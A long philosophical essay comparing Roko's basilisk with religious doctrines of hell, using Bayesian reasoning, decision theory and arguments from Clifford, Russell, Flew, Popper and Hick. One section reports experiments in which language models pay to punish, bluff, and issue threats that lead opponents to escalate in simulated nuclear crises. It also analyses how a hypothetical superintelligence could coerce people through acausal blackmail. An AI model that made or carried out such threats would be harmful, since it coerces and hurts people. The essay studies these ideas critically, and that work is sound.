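Most religious experiences are of a presence, love, or guidance. They are evidence about whether God exists, but they do not distinguish well between a God who maintains a hell and one who doesn't. Suppose a sceptic starts with the credences in the first column below, then accepts that the testimony is ten times as probable if either kind of God exists as it is if there is no God.

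| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| No God | 0.990 | 0.908 |
| God without hell | 0.008 | 0.073 |
| God with hell | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Hell becomes about nine times as probable, although nobody in the example has testified to it, while the basilisk becomes no more probable. But hell is still only a quarter as probable as a God without a hell, as it was before. A believer needs evidence about hell itself to change that ratio.

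Scripture is the main candidate for evidence of hell, and Christians and Muslims who trust their texts on other grounds will give it a lot of weight. Some people also report visions of hell, or torment when they came close to death. These reports are much rarer than reports of a loving presence, and a medieval monk's vision of fire was hardly independent evidence when he had heard sermons about it all his life. Such visions also don't usually establish that the punishment is endless or that it falls on unbelievers. Annihilationists and universalists reject endless punishment, yet they can accept nearly all of the testimony to God and most of the same scripture.

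### Whether punishing gods spread because they are useful

How strongly common belief in divine punishment counts as evidence for it depends heavily on how likely people would be to believe in it if it didn't exist. One well-known explanation, which the psychologist Ara Norenzayan set out at length in 2013, is that such beliefs help large groups cooperate. People in a small band can watch each other, but strangers in a city can't, and belief in a god who sees everything and punishes cheats might partly make up for that. Groups with such beliefs could then grow, spread and displace other groups.

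Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested part of this in 2016 with 591 people in eight communities, from hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to villagers in Fiji. Each player divided 30 coins between two cups, one for a stranger in a distant place who shared the player's religion and the other for the player or someone in the local community. Before each roll of a two-coloured die, the player silently picked a cup. If the die showed one colour, the coin was supposed to go into that cup, and if it showed the other, into the remaining cup. Players could cheat without being caught because the choice was private, but an honest player would put about half the coins in each cup. People who described their god as more punishing and better informed about human conduct put more coins in the stranger's cup.

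Martin Lang and colleagues extended the work in 2019 to 2,228 people in 15 populations and added a game in which players openly divided money. People who believed in watchful, punishing gods again favoured local people less and were more generous to distant members of their own religion. The results for people of other religions varied from place to place.

These studies found correlations, but experiments testing for a cause have had mixed results. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Norenzayan had people unscramble sentences before dividing $10 with a stranger. Those whose sentences included religious words such as "God" and "sacred" gave away $4.22 on average, while the rest gave $1.84. Gomes and McCullough repeated the experiment in 2015 with a much larger group and found no such effect.

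To study whether belief in gods came before large societies, Joseph Watts and colleagues (2015) compared 96 Austronesian cultures in a region stretching from Madagascar to Easter Island. They used the family tree of the cultures' languages to infer the order in which beliefs and political institutions appeared. Belief in some kind of supernatural punishment, for instance by ancestral spirits, tended to come before political complexity, while belief in a moralizing high god tended to come after it.

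In 2019, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues published a larger study in *Nature* with a clearer result. Using Seshat, a database of historical societies, they examined 414 societies from the past 10,000 years and concluded that belief in moralizing gods generally appeared after the great increases in social complexity, so it could not have caused them. Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that for about 60% of the entries in the analysis, Whitehouse's team had treated missing information about moralizing gods as evidence that there were none. Societies without writing leave few traces of their beliefs, so this assumption makes moralizing gods seem to arrive with writing, which tends to come with large states. Without the assumption the conclusion no longer held, and Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021.

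The team published a new analysis with revised data in 2022 and again concluded that moralizing gods came late. In a related study that year, Peter Turchin and colleagues compared several explanations and found that warfare, supported by the available resources, drove the growth of both complex societies and moralizing religions. On that account, neither did much to cause the other.

So Norenzayan's explanation is fairly well supported as a claim about how believers behave today, but much less so as a claim about history. That weakness does little to help someone who argues that hell is real. If belief in punishing gods did not build large societies, it may have spread through war or because it suited rulers, and none of these explanations requires the gods to exist. The case for hell would be stronger if the belief had no plausible natural explanation, but there are now several.

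Even a complete natural explanation of why people believe in hell would not show that hell doesn't exist. In the foreword to Lebens's book, the philosopher Daniel Rynhold imagines learning Pythagoras' theorem in a dream from a man in a flaming pie. The theorem is still true, and Rynhold says that what matters is whether a belief survives rational scrutiny later. A god might also use culture to spread a true warning. But while the dreamer can prove the theorem after waking, nobody can prove that hell exists, so its defenders have to rely on scripture, particular miracles and philosophical arguments.

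### Whether testimony justifies action

These studies make it hard to hold that people would have only a 1 in 20 chance of coming to believe in punishing gods without help from a real one. A chance of at least 1 in 2 seems more reasonable, and in that case the number of believers at most doubles the odds of divine punishment. The studies have less bearing on personal experiences of God, and almost none on particular events. If several people independently reported seeing the same miracle, for example, historians would have to assess that case separately.

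This puts hell ahead of the basilisk, but how far ahead depends on how someone judges those cases. A reader who finds the evidence for the resurrection of Jesus respectable may put hell thousands of times ahead, while one who thinks all the reports have ordinary causes may put the two close together. The difference is enough to justify investigating hell, at least for people who have never looked into it, because there is a lot of evidence to examine and some of it could change their minds. There is much less material that bears on whether the basilisk would punish anyone.

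Acting on the threat of hell requires more evidence, because believers disagree about how to escape it. The testimony of ten Christians and ten Muslims may make God's existence more likely, but the two groups give opposite advice about whether to worship Jesus. Even Lebens, who lets his readers ignore every rival religion, spends most of his book arguing for God and for the revelation at Sinai before he asks them to commit. A person without roots in a religion needs at least as much evidence, and it must support one particular religion and its hell, which the testimony of believers in general does not do.

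## The case that a possible machine deserves more attention than a god

The basilisk has no scripture or witnesses to support it, but it doesn't require a supernatural being. Someone who thinks the physical world is all there is would have to be fundamentally wrong about the universe for hell to exist, whereas a superintelligence could exist if engineers kept improving a kind of machine that people already use. Such a person might reasonably give God a credence of one in a million and superintelligence one in two.

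The evidence that people could build such a machine is also growing. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for two new versions of its Claude model reported advances in coding, problem-solving, and novel mathematical and scientific reasoning. The evidence for hell changes much more slowly, since most of it is old texts and arguments.

People can also influence a machine before it exists. Its developers choose how to train it, and governments can restrict what developers build, but nobody can change a god's character. If two threats were equally likely and equally bad, it would make sense to spend more on the one that research could change.

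This is a good case for paying attention to powerful AI, but a much weaker one for paying attention to the basilisk, which also has to do something very specific once it exists.

### The steps that must all hold

At least six things must be true for the basilisk to threaten a particular reader. The figures below are made up to show how the calculation works, and each assumes that all the steps above it are true.

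| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| People build a superintelligence | 0.8 |
| It can identify people from the past, or recreate them | 0.2 |
| The suffering of a recreation is a threat to you | 0.3 |
| It has a motive to punish people for what they did before it existed | 0.01 |
| It punishes people for failing to help, and not for something else | 0.3 |
| Your help would change how it treats you | 0.1 |

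The product is 0.0000144, or about 1 in 70,000. If superintelligence became certain, it would rise only to about 1 in 56,000. Raising the probability of the motive from 0.01 to 0.1 would bring it to about 1 in 7,000. For someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely, evidence about the motive could therefore change the estimate for the basilisk much more than further progress in AI could.

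Some of the other steps are harder than they look. A person who died in 2015 may have left thousands of emails, but a machine can't recover memories that left no trace, so its copy might be closer to an actor playing the person. On the third step, some people who worry about the basilisk say they can't tell whether they are the original or a copy already running in a simulation. If they are a copy, the suffering would be their own. The last step is doubtful because one person's donation might make no difference, or might speed up a different AI. An ordinary donation also would not satisfy the demand in Roko's post.

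Multiplying guesses like these can mislead in both directions. Suppose someone estimates that 3 in 1,000 of all possible superintelligences would punish people for failing to help, and enters 0.003 in the fifth row. That figure already includes the chance that the AI has a motive to punish, which the fourth row also counts. Counting it twice makes the product 100 times too small. Dividing a scenario into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability can also make almost anything look impossible.

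A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. If superintelligence arrives within a few decades, many people who read about the basilisk will still be alive. The AI would not need to recreate them, so whether a copy counts as the same person would not matter. If the second and third steps are treated as certain for those people, the figures above give about 1 in 4,200. So rapid progress in AI supports the first step of Roko's argument, and also helps the argument a little by making the second and third less important.

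### Why punish afterwards?

By the time the AI exists, everyone will already have helped or failed to help. Punishing those who didn't help would use up resources and could not make the AI arrive any sooner. Roko's argument therefore depends on an unusual view of rational choice, which is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory among academics, judges an action only by what it causes. The agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, so CDT treats the chance that the copy cooperates as a fixed number *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* on average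 and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so defecting is always better. The agent and its copy both reason this way and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) was one attempt to avoid this result. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning takes place. The two copies must then do the same thing, so they cooperate. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed, an agent also picks the best overall policy and follows it even when breaking it looks better.

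Roko's argument applied this kind of reasoning to threats. Suppose that Bob, the future program whose source code Alice can read, wants her to leave him $100, and that punishing her would cost him $1 and do her $1,000 worth of harm. The possible policies have these results:

| | Alice pays | Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes refusal | Bob +100, Alice −100 | Bob −1, Alice −1,000 |
| Bob never punishes | Bob +100, Alice −100 | Bob 0, Alice 0 |

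If Bob follows CDT, he sees that Alice has already decided and that punishing her would only cost him $1. Alice can read this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he can reason that Alice is working through his code and will have foreseen whatever he decides. Being a program that punishes then seems to earn him $100 without his ever having to punish her, because Alice pays.

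But Alice can reason in the same way. If she will refuse no matter what Bob's code contains, and Bob knows this, a policy of punishing costs him $1 and gains him nothing. The table has two stable results. In one, Bob punishes refusal and Alice pays, and in the other, Bob never punishes and Alice refuses. Roko's argument works only if the AI can somehow get people to take its policy as given without having to take theirs as given.

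An AI that starts out following CDT would probably not turn itself into the kind of agent Roko feared. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent that expects others to make predictions about it later has reason to change its own code so that it keeps its commitments, because keeping them affects those predictions. But it has no reason to extend the change to predictions people made earlier, since nothing it does now can cause those. People who read Roko's post in 2010 made their predictions before the machine existed. To have a motive to punish them, the machine would need something like TDT or UDT from the beginning, either because its developers chose it or because it emerged in training.

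### Why a bluff would do

Yudkowsky has argued that even an AI with the right decision theory would face two large obstacles to blackmailing people this way. The first is that people know far too little about the AI. Alice has Bob's complete source code, while a person thinking about the basilisk has a few paragraphs of speculation. In 2014 he wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

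The second obstacle is that bluffing is cheaper than punishing. The AI would like people in the past to believe in the threat, but it would rather not spend anything on carrying it out. Let *H* be the value to the AI of getting help from everyone who hears the threat, and *C* the cost of punishing those who don't help. Let *q*₁ be the share who help if the AI really would punish, and *q*₂ the share who help if it would not. Punishing is worthwhile only if

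*H* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂) > *C*.

If people can't tell a real threat from a bluff, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal and the left side is zero. The number of frightened people doesn't matter if they would have been equally frightened of a machine that was never going to hurt them.

Someone who fears the basilisk might reply that the gap doesn't have to be large. A machine with the resources of a solar system could torture a few thousand copies using almost none of those resources, while arriving a day earlier might save many lives. If *H* were a trillion times *C*, a gap of more than one in a trillion would be enough, and nobody can prove that the gap is smaller than that.

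But there is also no good reason to think that it is positive. People who read Roko's post reacted to what he wrote and to their own anxieties, and both would have been the same whatever some future machine was going to do. Better knowledge of the machine might even make them less helpful. Roko himself responded by opposing the building of such an AI. If most people reacted as he did, *q*₁ would be lower than *q*₂, and a real intention to punish would delay the machine's arrival.

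Yudkowsky also thought it obvious that an AI with humanity's considered values, like the one in Roko's post, would not torture people for having heard an argument. Later versions of the basilisk avoid this objection by giving the machine a selfish goal that it can pursue only if it exists. That makes its cruelty easier to explain, but people would have much less reason to want such a machine built, and the obstacles about knowledge and bluffing remain.

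### Refusing to give in

Many people first respond to the basilisk by saying they would simply refuse. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a serious argument for refusing, using an example called mechanical blackmail. The argument is based on functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to TDT.

A blackmailer has information that would ruin both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays, because the program is already running when the demand arrives and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she targets that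 agent. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) refuses, because it compares being the kind of agent that pays, which loses $1,000, with being the kind that refuses, which never receives a demand.

If the blackmailer sometimes threatens a refuser by mistake, refusing can still be the better policy. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusers lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while payers lose $1,000. Above 0.1%, refusers lose more than payers, so paying is the better policy under FDT. In general, if meeting the demand costs *d* and the threatened harm is *D*, refusing is better as long as the error rate is below *d*/*D*.

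The basilisk is in one way an easier case, because the blackmailer's program runs automatically, while the AI would have to decide to punish people after it had lost any chance of influencing them. If it knew that people would refuse whatever it did, *q*₁ and *q*₂ would again be equal, and it would have no reason to punish them. Refusing is also simple. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive.

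The size of the threat makes it a harder case, though. If the punishment were a billion times worse than helping, refusal would be the better policy under the formula only if the chance of punishment by mistake were below one in a billion. That limit falls as the punishment gets worse, and for an endless punishment it would be zero. The calculation favors the basilisk, because it assumes that people who help are always safe. Even so, FDT doesn't support refusing every threat regardless of its size.

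Other people's choices also matter. If the AI treats everyone separately, it has no reason to threaten someone who would refuse. But it might adopt a single policy for everybody because many people would give in, and then punish the refusers to keep that policy consistent. It might also commit itself to punishing refusers whatever they had committed to. In the table for Alice and Bob, each wants the other to have to accept their policy, and no accepted theory establishes which of them succeeds.

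The theory behind refusal is also unfinished. To apply FDT, an agent has to work out what would be different if a fixed piece of reasoning had produced another answer. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to formalize this. The open problems in *Functional Decision Theory*, published two years later, still included how an agent could discover such connections from observation. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, which reward agents for what they do, regardless of which theory they follow. But they had no formal definition of fairness and no proof that FDT is the best theory.

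This uncertainty also weakens the argument for the basilisk, because the claim that the AI would punish depends on the same incomplete theory and needs much more of it to be true. Someone who rejects TDT and its relatives and accepts CDT has no proof that refusing works, but also no reason to expect the punishment.

### Threats that do not depend on the victim's response

Resolving to ignore an asteroid doesn't change its path, so the only useful questions are how likely it is to hit the Earth and whether anyone can deflect it. Ignoring an AI that destroys people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal offers no protection either, because the AI isn't trying to influence them.

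The hell of most traditional theology also differs from blackmail. If God punishes people because they deserve it, the punishment doesn't need to change anyone's behaviour. A sinner who resolves never to give in to threats deserves just as much punishment, and perhaps more. An all-powerful god would save nothing by bluffing, and many believers hold that God cannot lie. If hell is instead the natural result of separation from God, ignoring the warning would be like ignoring a warning about a cliff.

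Some believers do describe hell partly as a deterrent, and the arguments about bluffing have some force against their view. A merciful god who only wanted people to behave well could warn them of hell and then leave it empty. But a believer who thinks justice requires hell can reject that argument without any special decision theory.

On this point, a god is harder to dismiss than a machine. Anyone who rejects hell needs reasons to doubt that God exists or that he punishes people this way. But someone can accept that a ruthless superintelligence is coming and still see no motive for it to punish people who failed to help.

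### How current AI systems handle such choices

A future AI's decision theory will depend partly on how people train it, and researchers can already study this in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind most chatbots. In Newcomb's problem, a common test, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what is in the closed one. FDT recommends taking only the closed box, and so does evidential decision theory (EDT), which favours the action that would be the best news about the world.

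In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* informally tested seven leading models on Newcomb's problem, and all of them took one box. Among philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the most popular answer was to take both boxes, at about 39%. When the prize in the closed box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, two of the seven models changed their answers, which suggests that their choices had depended more on the size of the prize than on a principle.

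A larger test, DTBench, has 407 questions about what the theories imply and 130 about which answers a model favours, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. More capable models tend to favour EDT over CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked for the correct theory.

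The decision theories that current models favor in their answers are closely related to the one Roko relied on. This makes his fourth step slightly less far-fetched than it was in 2010, when it was unclear why any AI would reason this way. But FDT also has the best-developed argument for refusing blackmail, and a model can favor a theory in its answers without following it.

Most of the test questions can't show whether a model would give in to a threat, either. An agent following EDT pays in the case of mechanical blackmail and one following FDT refuses, but both make the same choice in Newcomb's problem. A reader commenting on *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* examined the questions where Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of them and different answers on only 2.

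Training can change these preferences. The experiment on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, trained it on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself and scored each answer by how well it did against the others in its group. A cooperative answer could never score above the group's average, so the training gradually favoured defection. Afterwards Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory, even in abstract discussion. Developers are unlikely to use exactly this training for a public model, but ordinary training with several interacting models might have a similar, weaker effect. An AI that learned to follow CDT this way would have no reason to punish people for the past, but it would be easier to blackmail.

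*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do rather than which theory they endorse. Nine models played a single prisoner's dilemma, each told how similar its decisions were to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never above that. Each setting had only ten samples, but the differences between models were large.

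Some models can therefore act on a connection that isn't causal, as the basilisk would have to, but they did so when they were told that the other player made similar decisions. A person's vague idea of a superintelligence has very little in common with how it would reason, so the two would be near the bottom of the similarity scale. Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A reasoner can evidently treat a connection as real when there is none, and a person who feels bound to a future machine may be making the same mistake.

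Experiments on punishment give a less reassuring result. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models watch one player treat another unfairly and then decide whether to pay to punish the offender. The game then ended, so punishing could not benefit the model later. GPT-4o punished the offender in 98 of 100 cases, while o1, which is designed to reason at length before answering, did so in 59. Reasoning also reduced this kind of punishment in Google's models, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished in all 100 cases, compared with 95 for its ordinary model.

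This weakens the argument that an AI would never punish people once it had nothing to gain. The argument assumes an agent that pursues its goals efficiently, but models trained on human writing may also have picked up human habits of retribution. These are older models, though, and they accepted a small penalty to enforce fairness in a game, which is very different from torturing people for not having donated to AI research. If a future AI did punish out of a sense of justice, it would resemble the god of traditional theology more than Roko's blackmailer, and refusing to give in to threats would not stop it.

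Other experiments show that punishment varies widely between models. In public goods games, players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes one model that decided against punishing because it might start a cycle of retaliation, and another that stopped contributing in the last round because nobody could punish it any more. Both considered the future effects of their choices, as CDT prescribes. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some models punished the highest contributors from the first round, before they had anything to retaliate for, while a larger model punished low contributors. A machine that punished the highest contributors would be more dangerous to Roko's donors than to the people who ignored him.

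In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats more directly by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose what to do, so it could bluff. The models did bluff, and their threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. None of them chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. These were games between machines in an openly hostile setting, and human donors might behave differently. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a clever agent would see threats as a reliable way to get help.

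Experiments like these can't show what goals a superintelligence will have, but developers can use them to find out whether a model makes threats or carries them out, and can then try to train it not to. Someone who still fears the basilisk has a better reason to support that work than to obey its supposed demands, because the research might make a punishing machine less likely, while obeying would help bring one about.

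## The case that untestable threats deserve no attention

Someone can dismiss hell and the basilisk without deciding which has better support. If nobody has good evidence for either, and nobody could get decisive evidence in time, perhaps neither should be weighed at all. On this view, a person who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous torments already takes the threats too seriously. The best-known arguments for this view date from between 1877 and the 1960s. Most are about God, but they apply to any warning that nobody can check.

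### Believing on insufficient evidence

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in a ship he knows is old, poorly built and often in need of repairs. An overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, decides to trust in Providence, and sincerely comes to believe that it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

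Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths, and says he would be equally guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. He includes beliefs that seem harmless, because he thinks careless believing is a habit that spreads. He also says that a man who is too busy to study a question should have no time to form a belief about it.

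Clifford also considers a Muslim who cites Muhammad's excellent character as a reason to accept his warning that unbelievers will be damned. Clifford replies that good character is evidence of honesty, but it doesn't show that Muhammad had any way of knowing what happens after death. The Buddha, whose followers admire him just as much, taught something incompatible. Clifford thinks we should believe other people only if we have reason to think both that they are honest and that they know what they're talking about. We can believe a chemist, because other chemists could repeat the work. But we shouldn't believe an old whaler who reports that the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole, however honest he is, because he has never been there.

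Roko had not observed the future either, but he gave an argument, and readers can check an argument without trusting the person who made it.

For matters beyond anyone's experience, Clifford lets us assume that what we do not know is like what we do know. Certain bright lines in sunlight match the lines hot hydrogen produces in a laboratory, so we may believe the sun contains hydrogen. In the same way, someone might expect future AI systems to resemble today's in some respects, but nobody has ever met anything that punishes people for having failed to create it. Clifford's rule excludes belief in hell entirely, because he says no evidence can justify believing in something outside the uniformity of nature. This goes too far. If a god sometimes acted outside the ordinary course of nature, the rule would allow only the eyewitnesses to believe it, however good their testimony was.

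His basic rule does not depend on that principle. But he never says how much evidence is enough, so a Christian who finds the historical evidence for the resurrection convincing can accept the rule and claim to satisfy it.

### The teapot and the gardener

Russell (1952), in *Is There a God?*, an article that the London magazine *Illustrated* commissioned but never printed, complained that many religious people expect sceptics to disprove their doctrines. If he claimed that a china teapot too small for any telescope to detect was orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, he argued, nobody could prove him wrong. But if he said that it was therefore presumptuous to doubt the teapot, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. He added that if ancient books affirmed the teapot and schools taught it to children, the doubters would look eccentric.

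Russell (1956) made the same point in a letter. He had no proof that the gods of Olympus and Valhalla do not exist, and proving that something does not exist is almost always impossible. He claimed only that there was no positive evidence for them or for the Christian God.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats "you can't prove there is no hell" as a reason to fear hell. But the teapot seems absurd, when many unproved things do not, because of what we already know about teapots. People make them, and in 1952 nobody could put one into orbit around the sun. That background knowledge made the teapot unlikely, and the rule that believers must supply the evidence did not make it any less likely. In 2018 SpaceX launched a car into an orbit that crosses that of Mars, and anyone who heard today that there was a teapot in the boot might not find the claim absurd. For hell, people disagree about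 the background knowledge too, since a theist thinks the world already contains good evidence of a god.

While he was still an atheist, Antony Flew thought that some religious claims fail at an earlier stage. His *Theology and Falsification*, first published in 1950, tells of two explorers who find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds are growing. One insists that a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no one cries out and the dogs never bark. The believer then decides that the gardener has no scent, makes no sound and feels no shocks. The sceptic finally asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

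Flew's worry is about meaning. To assert something is to deny its opposite, so if nothing would count against a statement, it asserts nothing. His main example is the claim that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child is dying of throat cancer and no help comes, believers may say that God's love is not merely human, or that it is inscrutable. Flew calls this "death by a thousand qualifications", and asks what would have to happen for them to admit that God does not love us.

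Defenders of the basilisk sometimes argue the same way. When told that a benevolent AI would not torture anyone, they imagine a selfish one. When told that the people it would punish are dead, they say it will simulate them, and if you say that you are not a simulation, they ask how you know. Each reply changes the threat to save it, and the new version needs its own evidence.

Changing a hypothesis can be legitimate, however, if the change can be tested. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers in the 1840s kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. This implied where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Flew's believer only adds features that make the gardener harder to find, and nobody has revised the basilisk in a way that makes it testable.

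In an early response to Flew, the philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that religious utterances express a general attitude to life and do not state facts. If he is right, "unbelievers will suffer forever" only expresses an attitude, so it poses no threat to unbelievers.

### Claims that no search can refute

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) used refutation for a different purpose, counting a theory as scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Newton's theory passes because it rules out many planetary movements that astronomers might have seen. Popper did not intend this as a test of truth or meaning. He thought determinism, the view that the present state of the world fixes its whole future, was irrefutable but false. He also pointed out that its opposite is equally irrefutable, and since they cannot both be true, irrefutability cannot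 make a theory true.

Popper's criterion classifies any claim that merely says something exists somewhere as unscientific. His example is that some sequence of Latin verses makes the Devil appear if recited in the right way at the right time and place. Nobody can refute this, because there will always be verses, places and ways of reciting that nobody has tried. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the simpler example of unicorns, since failing to see one in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Some claims of this form are sensible, such as "There is a safe chemical that cures cancer", which no number of failed drugs would refute.

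The claim that a machine will one day punish people who did not help to build it has no end date, so no number of years without such punishment can refute it. Adding a deadline, such as 2100, would make the claim refutable, but the refutation would come too late to help anyone deciding now.

Pelle's forum discussion *Karl Popper* (2019) reproduces the passage about the Devil. One commenter there would prefer a criterion that requires a claim to be both refutable and verifiable. Scientific laws would also fail this criterion, since nobody can check every case of "all metals expand when heated". The commenter accepts this and treats laws as policies for making decisions. That is a large concession to make in order to exclude the Devil, and it suggests that being testable in only one direction is too common a defect to justify ignoring a claim.

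Popper thought people could reject an irrefutable theory for other reasons. For example, he rejected the claim that a magic formula can cure every disease, because everything we know about diseases counts against it. He also recommended asking what problem a theory solves, and whether it does so better than its rivals. The basilisk does badly here because it doesn't help explain any observation. Hell at least addresses the problem that many cruel people die rich and unpunished. But a long, finite punishment would address it just as well, and neither would explain why anyone should suffer for choosing the wrong religion.

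### Being right too late

The philosopher of religion John Hick accepted Flew's demand that a factual claim should make some difference to experience, but thought Flew had looked for the difference in the wrong place. Hick (1960), in *Theology and Verification*, argued that we can sometimes verify a claim if it is true without being able to refute it if it is false. He gave the example of three sevens in a row in the decimal digits of π. Anyone who finds them has verified the claim, but if they never turn up, they might still be further along. (They do occur, within the first few thousand digits.)

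The claim that we survive death can also be confirmed if it is true but not refuted if it is false. If you survive, you will remember dying and know that you were right, but if death is the end, you won't be there to discover the mistake. Hick compares a believer and an atheist to two people travelling the same road, one of whom thinks it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. They may expect the same things along the way, but one of them will turn out to have been right when they round the last corner.

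This is a convincing answer to Flew's charge that such claims are empty, and it works equally well for threats. A person who wakes up in hell has verified the doctrine. Anyone punished by an AI could easily verify the claim "An AI will one day punish us", but if the claim is false, people may never know for certain.

If people build a superintelligence and it leaves everyone in peace for a century, that will be strong evidence against the basilisk, although a believer could still expect a later machine to carry out the threat. A hell doctrine could be more or less refuted only if there is an afterlife and it turns out to be kind. Both threats are therefore more accurately described as testable only when it is too late. The claim that Flew's gardener exists is even less testable, because the believer has qualified away every experience that could reveal him.

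Hick acknowledges that the traveller cannot use the city at the end of the road as evidence now. Being verifiable gives the claim a definite meaning but does not make it more probable.

### What an untestable claim does to a credence

Suppose Ann has a credence of 1 in 100 in some doctrine of hell, and Ben has a credence of 1 in 1,000,000. Neither has ever met anyone who came back from hell. If the damned never return, this is what both of them should expect whether or not hell exists, so its probability is 1 either way. By Bayes' rule, Ann's new credence is

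(1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.01,

which is where she started. Ben also stays where he was. An observation with a probability of 0.3 either way would have the same result, because the 0.3 cancels. A thousand years of such observations would leave Ann at 1 in 100 and Ben at 1 in 1,000,000.

If nobody can test a claim, neither that fact nor the lack of a refutation changes how probable it is, so the sceptic and the believer are both wrong to use them as evidence.

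By contrast, an astronomer might warn that a comet will hit the Earth in five years and name three nights when it should appear at particular points in the sky. If the warning is right, there is a 90% chance of seeing the comet each night, allowing for clouds. If it is wrong, there is a 1% chance each night that something else will appear at the predicted point. Suppose the nights are independent and a listener initially gives the warning a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

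| | Comet seen every night | Comet never seen | Threat with no earlier predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After one night | 1 in 112 | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After two nights | 0.45 | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After three nights | 0.99 | 1 in 9.7 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Each sighting is 90 times as probable if the warning is right than if it is wrong, so three sightings make a very unlikely warning nearly certain. The astronomer also risked being discredited, because finding nothing all three times would have made the warning about a thousand times less credible. People can therefore learn whether to worry before any impact.

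A failed search can also lower the probability that something exists, even when it cannot rule it out. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a lost ring is in one of a hundred drawers, and that it is equally likely to be in any of them. After you have searched fifty drawers without finding it, your estimate should fall to 1 in 3. Popper held that no observation could lower the probability of his claim about the Devil, but he was imagining an infinite universe in which almost anything happens somewhere. Claims about the damned and the unbuilt machine are harder to assess than the claim about the ring because nobody can carry out even part of the search.

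Most real religions make some claims that people can check, such as claims about what happened in first-century Jerusalem, and evidence for these can make the rest more credible. Clifford resisted this inference. He thought that if a visitor who appeared to be an angel gave him information that turned out to be correct, he would still have no right to believe the visitor about matters that nobody can check.

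A numerical example shows how far he was right. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that an apparent angel is genuine and telling the truth about hell, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is imaginary but draws on things the person has half noticed. Otherwise it is a mere dream. If the visitor then predicts several eclipses correctly, the person can rule out a mere dream. The other two explanations account for the predictions equally well, so the half-noticed facts remain a thousand times as probable as the angel. The person's credence in hell has risen a thousandfold, to about 1 in 1,000, but more correct eclipse predictions would have no further effect. Raising it further would require evidence that a genuine angel explains better than half-noticed facts do.

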